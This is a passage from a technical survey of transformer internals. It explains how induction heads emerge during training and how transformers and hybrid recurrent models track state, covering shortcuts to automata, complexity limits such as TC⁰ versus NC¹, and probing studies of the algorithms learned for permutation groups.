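2. **Matching:** the untrained first layer leaves a faint trace of each item at the position of its label. Once the output works, the second layer can use this trace to find the right label.
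3. **Previous-token attention:** with the other two in place, a sharper record pays off immediately, so this part forms quickly.

Matching and previous-token attention both appear after a time proportional to N², where N is the number of pairs in the context, so for large N, doubling the number of pairs makes the circuit take about four times as long to form. The proof assumes that all weights start at zero, that every training step averages over all possible data, and that the question always concerns the last pair.

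*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that induction heads hardly formed, if at all, with a context of only 32 tokens, although the previous result seems to imply that long contexts hinder them. Repetition probably explains the difference. In the task of Muşat and colleagues, only one pair is relevant however long the context, whereas a longer stretch of ordinary text contains more repeated tokens. Induction also needs reliable repetition, meaning that the same token tends to follow a repeated token each time. The pretraining study measured both properties, but its proposed thresholds for them are speculative.

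*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) relates the two effects in one theorem. If b of the n blocks in a context are relevant to the question, and n is much larger than b, the training signal for the induction circuit is proportional to b and of order b/n. On this account, the share of the context that is relevant matters more than the context's length.

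### Holding parts of the circuit fixed

In the toy model, the plateau disappears when two of the three parts work from the start. Singh and colleagues tested whether the same happens in a transformer. Their model saw two handwritten characters with labels, then a third character of the same kind as one of the first two, and had to give its label. Each sequence used labels drawn at random from five possibilities, so the model could not memorise which label went with which character.

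The model's accuracy first plateaued at 50 per cent, when it was choosing between the two labels in the context. Its loss then dropped sharply as induction heads formed, and accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent. To isolate parts of the circuit, the researchers trained the network again with only one active second-layer head. Throughout training, they used a method they call clamping, which overwrites the activations of chosen parts with the values that a working circuit would produce.

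| Parts that worked from the start | Course of the loss |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Previous-token attention | Much the same |
| Whole first layer | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and copying | Nearly smooth fall |
| First layer and matching | Smooth fall |

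The plateau disappeared only when the model had one part left to learn. Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact: the first layer, which records the previous token, and the induction head's matching and copying operations. In earlier explanations, researchers focused on the first layer and matching, and assumed that copying was easy.

Clamping is stronger evidence than watching the parts develop together, because it changes one part and shows the effect on the others. The division into three still depends partly on judging which curves look smooth, but a separate experiment supports it. Increasing the number of character classes slowed matching but not copying, while increasing the number of labels slowed copying but not matching. Either change delayed the drop in the full network. Singh and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary might delay induction heads in language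 models for the same reason, but they did not test this.

The full network had eight heads in its second layer, and several became induction heads although one was enough. Accuracy was about 98 per cent with only the strongest head left, and almost the same with only that head removed. Networks with one active second-layer head also learned the task, but later, so the extra heads seem to speed up learning.

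### Repetition and variety in the training data

A model can also be trained on data where it could either look up an answer in the context or memorise it. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, gave every class of item a permanent label, so that either method would work. The model read eight item–label pairs and had to label a ninth item. In the main experiments, the ninth item's class appeared at least once among the eight. Reddy then tested the model on new classes, which it could label only by using the context, and on familiar classes absent from the context, which it could label only from memory.

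Two properties of the data favoured the use of context:

- **Burstiness**, the number of times the relevant class appears in one context. Each repetition is another demonstration of the answer.
- **The number of classes.** More classes make it harder to memorise all the labels.

Reddy argues that whichever method first brings the loss near zero, memorising the classes or using the context, leaves little gradient for learning the other. When a few classes were common and many were rare, as words are in ordinary language, the model memorised the common ones and used the context for the rest.

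Singh and colleagues found that more classes delay induction heads, which appears to contradict Reddy's finding. Their labels changed with every sequence, so the model could not memorise them, and extra classes only made matching harder. In Reddy's task, extra classes also slow memorisation, which competes with induction heads.

Repeating a class may not be enough for in-context learning if the items within it look different. *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling* (2025) trained a small three-layer GPT-2 model on images and labels. With repeated classes alone, no previous-token head formed and the model did not learn from context. When the context also contained exact copies, the head formed and the model learned from context. Text contains many exact copies because tokens recur in identical form.

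Reddy also found a partial solution before the sudden drop. There were 32 possible labels but only eight in each context, so the model could raise its accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8 by guessing among those eight. His simplified model of training shows why this matters. It has one parameter for each stage of the circuit: β for previous-token attention, α for matching and ξ for the final classifier. With N pairs in the context and L possible labels,

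y = α · e^β / (e^β + N)

z = ξ · (e^y − 1) / (e^y + 2N)

z′ = ξ · e^y / (e^y + 2N)

loss = ln(1 + (N − 1) e^(−z) + (L − N) e^(−z′))

Here y is the strength of the match with the correct label. The logit of the correct label exceeds those of the other labels in the context by z, and those of labels not in the context by z′. Each stage affects the output only through the next one, so β has no effect without α, and neither has any effect without ξ.

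With N = 8, L = 32 and all three parameters at zero, the loss is ln 32, or 3.47 nats. While α is zero, z stays at zero, but z′ is ξ/17. Raising ξ therefore rules out the 24 absent labels and brings the loss towards ln 8, or 2.08 nats. This progress is slow, but a larger ξ makes matching useful, and α and β then grow rapidly.

If L equals N, there are no absent labels to rule out, and no parameter can lower the loss by itself. Reddy tested this case in the three-parameter model with a trained classifier. The model learned to use the context in only two of six training runs and reached a worse solution in the other four.

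The partial solution therefore helps in Reddy's task, while single-symbol counting seems to hinder learning in the Markov task. Guessing among the labels in the context probably helps because it trains the classifier that the induction circuit will need. Counting single symbols probably hinders learning because it draws the first layer towards the current symbol, which the model has to reverse before it can count pairs.

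### In-context learning can fade

Models that learn to use the context can later lose that ability. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained 12-layer models on 1,600 classes of handwritten characters with fixed labels. Every training context contained three examples of the class to be predicted, so the models could solve the task using the context alone. To test whether they used it, the researchers gave familiar characters new labels, chosen at random for each sequence.

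Accuracy on this test rose and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. The model gradually came to rely on memorised labels instead of context. Earlier experiments had stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, but these ran for up to 50 million.

Making the models deeper did not prevent the decline. More classes raised the peak and slowed the decline, and a moderately uneven mix of common and rare classes delayed it. With a very uneven mix, the models never learned to use the context. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, reduced the decline and may have eliminated it. Models in this setting can thus lose the ability to use the context without any sign of it in the training loss.

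In-context learning did not fade in Reddy's two-layer models. He suggests that larger networks trained on a limited set of data may slowly memorise it. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) models the two strategies as both helping each other and competing. In its experiments, in-context learning persisted when the example in the context exactly matched the query item.

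These results are weak evidence that language models will stop using context. Singh and colleagues also found fading with data built from the token embeddings of Llama models, but they grouped the tokens into artificial classes with permanent labels. In ordinary text, a new name or an invented term has no memorised continuation, so copying remains useful however long training lasts. Some heads in the Pythia language models lose their induction behaviour, but many become function-vector heads, which also support learning from examples.

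### Adding copying practice to ordinary text

If repetition drives the formation of induction heads, adding more of it to the training data might produce a model that learns better from context. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* tested this in models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Some trained only on natural text from the Pile. Others also trained on snippets that repeated 20 random tokens in the same order, snippets that repeated them in reverse, or a mixture of both. The reversed snippets controlled for the direction of copying and did not suppress induction. At first, half of the natural examples came with a snippet, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end of training. Models of the same size used the same amount of compute.

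In the two smaller sizes, copying practice produced slightly more induction heads, and in earlier layers. But at 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text had earlier and stronger peaks, and more heads with positive induction scores.

It also did not improve in-context learning. Average scores on 14 standard benchmarks were almost equal, with the best snippet model ahead of the natural-text model by 23.9 to 23.6 at 0.5 billion parameters and by 24.3 to 24.2 at 1 billion. On 19 few-shot tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, the results were similar at the smaller sizes, but the natural-text model was clearly better at 1 billion.

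The researchers then removed the 2 per cent of heads in each layer with the highest induction scores, with a minimum of one head per layer. The table compares natural text alone with natural text plus same-order copies. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, measured here on natural text, so lower is better.

| Parameters | Perplexity, natural text only | Perplexity, with copies | Few-shot change after ablation, natural text only | Few-shot change after ablation, with copies |
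|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 21.8 | 25.8 | −22.6% | −4.9% |
| 0.5 billion | 16.0 | 17.9 | −14.6% | −10.3% |
| 1 billion | 14.1 | 14.9 | −19.5% | −14.5% |

At every size, the models trained only on natural text depended more on their top induction heads than the models given early copying practice, possibly because that practice creates several heads that can replace one another, as in the small networks with redundant heads. However, the results for the smallest models are noisy, since removing random heads from the one trained only on natural text improved its few-shot score by 17 per cent. The selection of top induction heads also did not exclude function-vector heads, so some of the damage from removing them may come from losing heads that encode the task.

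The models trained on the snippets saw less natural text than the other models, which could explain their worse perplexity and might have cancelled a small benefit from copying. The snippets also consisted of random tokens, which give a model practice in exact repetition but not in recognising words with related meanings or inferring a task.

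## How can a model with few layers reproduce a long step-by-step computation?

An induction head needs only two layers however long the text is, because it only has to find one earlier token and copy it. Other tasks depend on every earlier input. For example, working out which of three cups hides a ball after a hundred swaps requires following every swap in order. Computing the current state after a sequence of updates is called state tracking.

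The standard formal model of such a task is a semiautomaton. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of input symbols, and a rule δ that gives the next state from the current state and the input:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

Here σₜ is the input at step t and qₜ is the state after it. Two small examples are important in what follows:

- **Parity counter:** the states are even and odd. An input of 1 switches between them and an input of 0 changes nothing, so 1, 0, 1, 1 leads from even to odd.
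- **Resettable memory:** the states are the values the memory can hold. Each input either writes a value or does nothing. After "write A, write B, nothing, nothing", the memory holds B.

A Rubik's Cube is a much larger example, with the six face turns as inputs.

The most direct way to follow the rule is to make one update at a time, as a recurrent neural network (RNN) does. An RNN keeps a vector as its state and updates it at every token, so 100 inputs take 100 steps in sequence. A transformer processes all positions at once and has a fixed number of layers. If each layer made one update, a 12-layer model could follow only 12 inputs. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that far fewer layers than inputs are enough, and worked out how the number of layers has to grow with the length of the input.

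### Two meanings of "shortcut"

Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if it gives the correct state at every position for every possible sequence of T inputs, and its depth (the number of layers) grows more slowly than T.

This definition alone allows useless solutions. A wide enough network could store the answer to every sequence, but there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, sequences of 100 binary inputs. A network could also store the effect of every possible block of √T inputs and process the √T blocks one at a time. For 100 inputs, this takes 10 layers and 1,024 stored blocks, but for 10,000 inputs it takes 100 layers and 2¹⁰⁰ stored blocks. Liu and colleagues therefore look for shortcuts whose width grows no faster than a fixed power of T.

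In machine learning, "shortcut" more often means a statistical shortcut, a rule that works on the training data but fails when the data change. For example, if a model learns the memory task from sequences that write a value at nearly every step, it could report the latest input and almost always be right, but this rule would fail on sequences with long gaps between writes. The shortcuts in the theorems are exact for every sequence of the given length. A trained network may learn such a shortcut only partly, however, and what it learns can then also fail when the data change.

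### Combining updates in pairs

The general solution works with updates instead of states. Each input defines a function from states to states, which one can write as a list. For a ball under one of three cups, the list 213 means that a ball at place 1 moves to place 2, a ball at place 2 moves to place 1, and a ball at place 3 stays there. Take three inputs:

- a = 213, which swaps places 1 and 2
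- b = 132, which swaps places 2 and 3
- c = 231, which moves everything one place on and the last place to the first

Two updates in a row amount to a single update of the same kind. Doing a and then b takes a ball from 1 to 2 to 3, from 2 to 1, and from 3 to 2, which is the list 312. The order of the updates matters, but the grouping does not: combining the first two and then adding the third gives the same result as combining the last two first. This property is associativity. It allows three rounds to replace eight steps for the sequence a b c a b a c a:

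| Stage | Combined updates |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 213, 132, 231, 213, 132, 213, 231, 213 |
| After round 1 | 312, 132, 231, 132 |
| After round 2 | 213, 321 |
| After round 3 | 231 |

A ball that starts at place 1 therefore ends at place 2. Following it one step at a time gives the same answer, since it moves through places 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 3, 1 and 2. Because each round doubles the length of the blocks, 100 inputs need seven rounds and a million need 20.

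A transformer can carry out one round per layer. In Liu and colleagues' construction, each position starts with the list for its own input. In each layer, one head attends to the position itself and another attends to an earlier position, which is 1 step back in the first layer, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. The MLP then combines the two lists. For example, the list at position 7 covers inputs 6 and 7 after the first layer, inputs 4 to 7 after the second and inputs 1 to 7 after the third. Every position thus ends up with a combined list for all inputs up to that point, and the list's entry for the starting state gives the current state.

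With n states, the construction needs a residual stream of only 2n + 2 numbers and an MLP whose width is proportional to n², regardless of the input length T. The weights must get larger as T grows, as must the match score of an induction head.

This associative algorithm works for any semiautomaton, including those with irreversible updates. In a memory with three values, for example, writing the value 1 is the list 111, because all three values become 1. If each head could attend to only a fixed number of positions, no algorithm could use less than logarithmic depth, because the number of inputs that can affect a position would grow by at most a constant factor per layer. Using fewer layers requires heads that attend to many positions at once.

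### Parity and memory in one layer

Parity depends only on the number of 1s in the input, not their order. A head that attends evenly to all positions computes the average input. If the number of inputs is also known, an MLP can recover the count of 1s from this average and take the remainder after division by 2. The average alone is not enough because three 1s among five inputs and six 1s among ten both average 0.6, but three is odd and six is even.

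Liu and colleagues solve this by adding a padding position with a value of zero, which takes just enough attention to leave each real input with a weight of 1/(2T). If T is 10, the sum is 0.15 for three 1s and 0.30 for six, so the MLP can distinguish them. The MLP acts as a lookup table with an entry for every possible count, so its width must grow in proportion to T. For parity with 100 inputs, the construction uses 800 neurons. With a periodic activation function, such as a sine, the width would not have to grow with T. Counting modulo any other number works the same way.

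For the resettable memory, only the latest write matters. A head can find it by giving position j the score

c · j/T if the input writes a value

c · (j/T − 1) if the input does nothing

Later positions score higher, but an input that does nothing never scores as high as a write. If a ten-token sequence has writes at positions 2 and 6, those writes score 0.2c and 0.6c, while the inputs after position 6 score between −0.3c and 0. When c is large, the softmax puts nearly all the weight on position 6, and the head copies the value written there. Unlike an induction head, this head finds the position without comparing tokens.

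### Building larger machines from counters and memories

Counters and memories become much more powerful when the state of one determines how another responds to its input. Liu and colleagues give the example of a car on a circular track that can advance or reverse its direction. Whether the number of earlier reversals is even or odd determines whether an advance adds to or subtracts from the car's position. One layer can compute this parity for every time step at once. An MLP then gives each advance the right sign, and another layer adds up the signed advances and takes the remainder after dividing by the number of positions on the track.

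The six permutations of three places, a group called S₃, behave like this car on a track with three places. Treat c as an advance and a as a reversal. Since c followed by a gives 132, b is an advance followed by a reversal. The eight inputs from before then become:

| Input | a | b | c | a | b | a | c | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals before it | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
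| Signed advance | none | −1 | +1 | none | −1 | none | −1 | none |

The signed advances add up to −2, which is the same as 1 on a track with three places. There are six reversals, so the car ends up facing forwards. The net effect is one advance, or 231, which matches the result of combining the updates in pairs.

In Liu and colleagues' construction, this method takes four layers for any number of inputs, and two of those layers only convert the updates from one form to another. Combining the updates in pairs takes fewer layers for up to eight inputs and more layers for more than 16.

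The Krohn–Rhodes theorem of 1965 shows that every semiautomaton can be decomposed in this way. The components form a cascade, in which each one receives the original input and the states of earlier components. Each component is either a resettable memory or a simple group. A group here is a set of reversible updates that includes the reverse of each update and the combination of any two. A simple group cannot be decomposed further, much as a prime number cannot be split into smaller factors.

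A modulo-3 counter with a button that resets it to 0 combines a memory with a group. One head can keep a running total that ignores resets, and another can attend to the latest reset and copy the total from that position. If the total is 7 now and was 5 at the reset, the counter reads 7 − 5 = 2.

### Why five objects are harder than three

A group is solvable if it breaks down entirely into counters modulo prime numbers. S₃ is solvable because it consists of a modulo-2 counter for the reversals and a modulo-3 counter for the advances. S₄, the group of all 24 permutations of four objects, is also solvable, but S₅, the group of all 120 permutations of five objects, is not. One can separate the odd permutations in S₅ from the even ones, but the 60 even permutations form a simple group, A₅. A counter cannot represent A₅ because the order of updates matters in A₅ but not in a sum.

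Exchanging two neighbouring updates has different consequences in S₃ and S₅. In S₃, it changes the result by at most a rotation, and rotations give the same result in any order, so a network that has handled parity can add up the rest. In S₅, it changes the result by an even permutation. But the order of even permutations of five objects also matters, and exchanging two of them can change the result by any even permutation. Separating out parity therefore does not leave a part of the problem where order is irrelevant.

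Liu and colleagues proved that if all the groups in a semiautomaton's decomposition are solvable, a transformer can simulate it with a number of layers that depends on the number of states but not on the sequence length T. This covers many cases, since A₅ is the only non-solvable group with fewer than 120 elements.

But the constants in the general theorem are enormous. For n states, the depth bound is 3n² log n + 7n, or about 200 layers for five states, and the width bound contains the term n to the power 2ⁿ, which exceeds 10²² for five states. By comparison, combining updates in pairs would handle 100 inputs in seven layers with a narrow network. The theorem gives only upper bounds, and a particular task, such as S₃, can need much less. The theorem describes how depth has to grow with length, but it is a poor guide to which algorithm a real model would use.

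### A line with walls

A better algorithm can remove even the dependence on the number of states. In a one-dimensional gridworld, the states form a line, and each input moves one place left or right unless a wall blocks the move. Liu and colleagues found a solution with two attention layers for a line of any length. Take four states, numbered 0 to 3, and start at 0:

| Move | Right | Right | Right | Right | Left | Left |
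|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of moves | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The sum ignores the walls, so it differs from the state after the blocked fourth move. The algorithm corrects for this as follows:

1. Go back from the present until the sums have taken as many distinct values as there are states. Here that means going back to the first move, which gives the values 1, 2, 3 and 4.
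2. Within that stretch, find the latest position with the highest sum and the latest with the lowest. If the highest is more recent, the state there was the right-hand wall, and if the lowest is more recent, it was the left-hand wall. Here the highest sum, 4, is more recent, so the state at that point was 3.
3. Add the change in the sum since then. The current state is 3 + (2 − 4) = 1.

The method works because the sum and the state change together unless a wall blocks a move. So if there are four distinct sums, the state has either crossed the whole line or run into a wall.

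The transformer's first layer computes the sums with uniform attention. Each head in the second layer attends to the latest position whose sum differs from the current one by a particular amount, so a line with four states needs seven heads. The MLP then finds which stretch is the most recent. With ordinary activation functions, this requires either an MLP whose depth grows with the logarithm of the number of states or a very wide one.

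### The limit on constant depth

No comparable method is likely to exist for S₅. Liu and colleagues proved that for any non-solvable semiautomaton and sufficiently large T, a transformer cannot simulate it if

- the number of layers does not depend on T,
- the width grows no faster than a fixed power of T, and
- the precision of each number is at most proportional to log T bits,

unless two classes of problems, TC⁰ and NC¹, turn out to be the same. The smallest such semiautomaton has five states, and its updates generate A₅.

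Both classes contain problems that logical circuits of polynomial size can solve. A TC⁰ circuit has constant depth, but its gates can take any number of inputs and test whether most of them are on. In an NC¹ circuit, each gate takes only a fixed number of inputs, such as two, but the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. The reverse is usually conjectured to be false, but this remains a major open question.

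One of the proof's two parts shows that a constant-depth transformer of this kind can do no more than a TC⁰ circuit. Each head adds up numbers from many positions, and majority gates can also do this in constant depth. The other operations involve only a fixed number of values at a time.

The other part uses a theorem that David Barrington published in 1986, which implies that tracking a non-solvable state is as hard as any problem in NC¹. His method translates a logical circuit into a sequence of permutations of five objects. For one statement, a permutation x stands for "true" and leaving everything in place stands for "false". A permutation y does the same for a second statement. The sequence applies the first statement's permutation, then the second's, then undoes the first, then undoes the second. Everything returns to its place if either statement is false, but if both are true, a suitable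 choice of x and y leaves a net change, so the sequence computes "and".

Nesting such sequences makes it possible to compute circuits with more layers. Each extra layer makes the sequence about four times as long, so a circuit of logarithmic depth needs a sequence of only polynomial length. If a constant-depth transformer could track the permutations of five objects, it could therefore evaluate every NC¹ circuit, and the two classes would be the same. The method fails in a solvable group because sufficiently deep nesting always returns everything to its place.

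If the conjecture is correct, every transformer with a fixed number of layers will get some sequences of permutations of five objects wrong once the sequences are long enough. Training cannot prevent this, and neither can making the model wider, unless the width grows faster than any fixed power of the sequence length.

The theorem describes how depth grows with sequence length but does not give the depth required for any particular length, so it does not rule out a two-layer model for 100 inputs. By combining updates in pairs, a model with 32 layers could in principle handle more than 4 billion inputs. The theorem also requires the correct state for every sequence, which leaves open whether a shallow network could be right on most of them. All these results concern what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, which does not determine what it will learn from data.

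### Adding layers or writing out the steps

A transformer can get past the limit if its depth grows with the length of the input. Combining in pairs works for S₅ as well as for S₃, so one more layer is enough to double the length a transformer can handle. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal analyse transformers of logarithmic depth in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025). The number of layers is usually fixed before training, but a model that reuses a block of layers could run it more often on longer inputs. Liu and colleagues describe their construction as almost recurrent because every round performs the same operation at a different distance.

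The model can also write down intermediate states, which is one use of a chain of thought. If it writes the state after each input, it can produce the next state by looking up only the last written state and one input, which a few layers can do. Each written token goes back into the model as input, so writing 100 states involves 100 passes through the layers, one after another. The theorem about constant depth applies to a single pass, not the whole process. Merrill and Sabharwal's *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) studies how such intermediate steps change what a transformer can compute.

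The number of written steps must grow with the input length. Writing down three intermediate states would not remove the limit, because a fixed number of passes through a fixed number of layers is still a fixed depth. The model also loses much of the speed of a shortcut, because it cannot write a state before it has written the states it depends on. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, training on written-out states together with a bias towards recent tokens led transformers to learn a step-by-step solution instead of a shortcut.

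### Recurrent layers in a language model

Replacing some attention layers with recurrent ones changes the limit on what a model can compute without writing out intermediate steps. The number of layers stays fixed, but the chain of updates inside each recurrent layer grows with the text. Ordinary RNNs can track the state of any semiautomaton, but they are slow to train because each update has to wait for the one before. Linear RNNs avoid this by making each update a linear function of the previous state. Linear updates are associative, so a computer can combine them in pairs instead of one after another.

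Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, tested this design in a language model with 7 billion parameters. Three of every four layers are a type of linear RNN called Gated DeltaNet, and the fourth uses attention. Each recurrent head stores a matrix S and updates it at every token:

Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − 2βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) + vₜkₜᵀ

I is the identity matrix. The key kₜ is a vector of length 1, vₜ is a value vector, and αₜ and βₜ are numbers between 0 and 1. The head computes all four from the current token. The last term adds new information, αₜ makes old information fade, and the part in brackets multiplies the component of S along kₜ by 1 − 2βₜ.

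If βₜ is close to 1, this factor is close to −1, so the stored value changes sign. This is enough for a parity counter: change the sign for an input of 1, and set βₜ close to 0 for an input of 0. Changing the sign along a diagonal direction can even swap two stored values. With k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 1,

I − 2kkᵀ = the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0)

which exchanges two coordinates. Any permutation of five objects takes at most four such swaps, so a few layers of this kind could follow a sequence of them, apart from small errors because α and β never quite reach 1.

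Without the factor of 2 before βₜ, the multiplier is 1 − βₜ, which lies between 0 and 1 and can never change a sign. According to Merrill and colleagues, the versions of Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 lack this factor, so recurrent layers alone do not give a model this ability.

Recurrent layers have a state S of fixed size, so they struggle to copy or recall details from a long text, which attention does well. Merrill and colleagues proved that a mixture of the two kinds of layer can solve some formal problems related to running computer code that neither can solve alone, and they report that hybrid models can learn such problems.

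They also write that transformers lack the expressive power to represent state tracking robustly, citing work by Merrill and Sabharwal. Taken literally, this claim is broader than the theorems of Liu and colleagues allow, since those theorems give constant-depth solutions for every solvable semiautomaton. The claim is accurate for non-solvable tasks of unlimited length if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. For other tasks, whether it is accurate depends on what "robustly" means, because a solution may exist but fail on inputs unlike those in training.

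Merrill and colleagues tested the hybrid on ordinary text by comparing it with Olmo 3 7B, a transformer with nearly the same number of parameters and similar training. The hybrid reached the same loss on web text with 35 per cent fewer training tokens, and the same accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, with 49 per cent fewer. These gains are large, but they are not direct evidence that the model tracks states. The researchers acknowledge that solving particular formal problems would not obviously help on a test like MMLU, and they offer a separate theoretical argument for the link.

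On code, the hybrid scored lower than the transformer after the main stage of training (17.1 to 19.6) and slightly higher after a further stage (32.9 to 32.1). That final lead was smaller than its lead on either group of multiple-choice questions, although code would seem more likely to benefit from state tracking, because running a program means updating its variables step by step.

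## Which shortcuts do trained models learn?

Liu and colleagues proved that shortcuts exist, but not that training finds them. Gradient descent can stall far from a solution that exists, and even learning parity is known to be a hard optimisation problem.

*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about training itself, but for much simpler networks. Two-layer networks with initial weights close to zero learn to combine a sequence of group elements one algebraic component at a time. To combine the elements perfectly, these networks need a width that grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Deeper networks can combine neighbouring elements in pairs and need far less width, but the researchers constructed those networks rather than deriving them from training.

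### Nineteen tasks and up to sixteen layers

Liu and colleagues tested which solutions training finds. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, to simulate 19 semiautomata, including counters, gridworlds, nested brackets and several groups of permutations. The models were trained on random sequences of 100 inputs and had to give the current state at every position, with the correct state provided for each position during training. Each model saw at most a million of at least 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences, so it could not succeed by memorising them.

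On every task, models of some depth reached over 99 per cent accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. The table shows the percentage of positions that the best of 20 runs got right on some of the tasks:

| Task | 1 layer | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, 9 states | 92.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity | 77.6 | 99.8 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.7 | 100 | 100 |
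| S₃ | 25.4 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| S₄ | 11.3 | 17.6 | 27.1 | 44.8 | 72.5 | 98.7 | 99.9 |
| A₅ | 12.5 | 23.1 | 46.7 | 98.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| S₅ | 7.9 | 11.8 | 19.7 | 28.4 | 51.8 | 97.2 | 99.9 |

Training often failed at depths where a solution exists. Seven layers are enough to process 100 inputs by combining updates in pairs, but the best seven-layer model reached only 32.8 per cent accuracy on S₅. Accuracy first passed 99 per cent at 13 layers.

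The number of layers models needed also doesn't distinguish solvable groups from non-solvable ones. S₄ has a constant-depth solution and A₅ probably has none, yet models learned A₅ with about half as many layers as S₄. The comparison is not quite fair, because the A₅ task had only three possible inputs and the S₄ task had eight. With three inputs, a layer might learn the combined effect of every short run of inputs. That would explain how a five-layer model reached 71.2 per cent on A₅, when five layers that only combined pairs would cover just the first 32 of the 100 positions. Liu and colleagues did not try to determine whether the networks had learned constant-depth or logarithmic-depth solutions.

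The best of 20 runs also overstates how well training usually works. On parity with 12 layers, the best run reached 100 per cent accuracy, but the median was 86.4 per cent. On a task with three parity counters at once, the best accuracy fell from 100 per cent with five layers to 80.6 per cent with 16, and the median with 16 was 48.4 per cent. In some runs, accuracy rose and then fell as training continued.

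The transformers also depended on having many correct states to learn from. When Liu and colleagues hid most of the states in the S₅ training data, the transformers' accuracy fell, but an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, still learned the task.

Liu and colleagues examined attention patterns for evidence of what the networks had learned. In a four-layer model trained on a gridworld, a first-layer head attended evenly to all earlier positions, as a head that sums the moves would. Some last-layer heads attended to the most recent positions where the state was at a wall, and to nothing before them. These patterns resemble the two-layer construction for the gridworld, but they show only which positions a head reads from, not what the network computes from them. The researchers call this evidence preliminary and do not claim that the networks implement the constructions in their proofs.

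### Four candidate algorithms

Li, Guo and Andreas went further by working out in advance what different algorithms would look like inside a model. They considered four ways to track permutations:

- **Sequential:** each layer applies one more update.
- **Parallel:** a fixed number of layers computes the state at every position at once, as in the constant-depth solution for S₃.
- **Associative:** each layer combines neighbouring blocks of updates, so the blocks double in length.
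- **Parity-associative:** early layers compute whether the total permutation is odd or even, and the model works out the rest associatively.

Li and colleagues tested for these algorithms with a form of activation patching. They corrupted a sequence by changing only its first permutation and ran the model on the result. After a chosen layer, they restored the clean activations at every position up to a cut-off. If the model then gives the clean answer, the restored positions contain the information about the first permutation that later layers need. The smallest cut-off that works shows how far along the sequence that information has moved by that layer.

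The table gives the number of positions the experimenter would have to restore in a sequence of eight permutations, assuming the parallel algorithm finishes in its second layer.

| Algorithm | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Parallel | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Associative | 2 | 4 | 8 |

We can use the same numbers to predict how well a probe for the current state should perform. After the second layer of the associative algorithm, for example, the first four positions hold their correct states, while later positions hold only the combined effect of their last four permutations. The number of positions where the probe succeeds should therefore double with each layer. In the sequential algorithm it should grow by one per layer, and in the parallel algorithm it should jump to include every position.

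The parity-associative algorithm gives a mixed pattern. If the changed permutation also changes the parity of the total, the last position contains the wrong parity after the early layers, and restoring earlier positions cannot correct it. If the parity stays the same, the pattern should match the associative algorithm's. Averaged over both cases, the results should include a region where restoring part of the sequence recovers about half of the effect. A probe for parity should succeed everywhere after a fixed number of layers, while a probe for the full state should improve gradually.

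### Two kinds of model

Li and colleagues generated a million sequences of 100 permutations for each of S₃ and S₅, and set aside a tenth for analysis. Their main model was Pythia-160M, a 12-layer language model pretrained on the Pile. They fine-tuned it to give the state after every permutation in a sequence. They also trained other Pythia and GPT-2 models, some of them from scratch.

The patching results fell into two groups, one matching the associative algorithm and the other the parity-associative algorithm. Both groups appeared on both tasks, sometimes among models that differed only in the order of their training data. The sequence length on which the state probes were accurate grew exponentially with depth, as expected under both algorithms. Probing and patching always placed a model in the same group.

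These results are strong evidence against the sequential algorithm, under which the probes would have improved by only one position per layer. At that rate, a 12-layer model could not have reached the end of 100 permutations. The results also count against the parallel algorithm, even on S₃, where a constant-depth solution exists. However, the models in the second group did compute parity in parallel.

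The two kinds of model differed most clearly when the patching results were separated by parity. In associative models, the pattern was the same whether or not the corruption changed the parity of the total. In parity-associative models, the pattern looked associative when the parity stayed the same and roughly parallel when it changed. On S₃, probes on parity-associative models gave the correct state a probability of about one third from around the second layer, as expected if the models encoded only the parity, since three of the six states are even and three are odd.

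In another test, Li and colleagues replaced the activation at one position at a time with zeros. In early layers, zeroing any position did a lot of damage. In later layers, the positions that mattered were farther apart, and in layers near the end no single position was essential, apart from the last, which they did not zero. This fits a process that gathers information into fewer and fewer positions.

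### Heads, geometry and the order of learning

A model can find the parity of a sequence by counting its odd permutations. In the parity-associative models, Li and colleagues found heads in the first few layers that attended mainly to odd permutations. They scored each head by the proportion of sequence lengths at which it attended significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones. The two highest scores in a parity-associative model were 90 and 86 per cent on S₃, and 84 and 81 per cent on S₅. No head in the associative models scored above 6 per cent.

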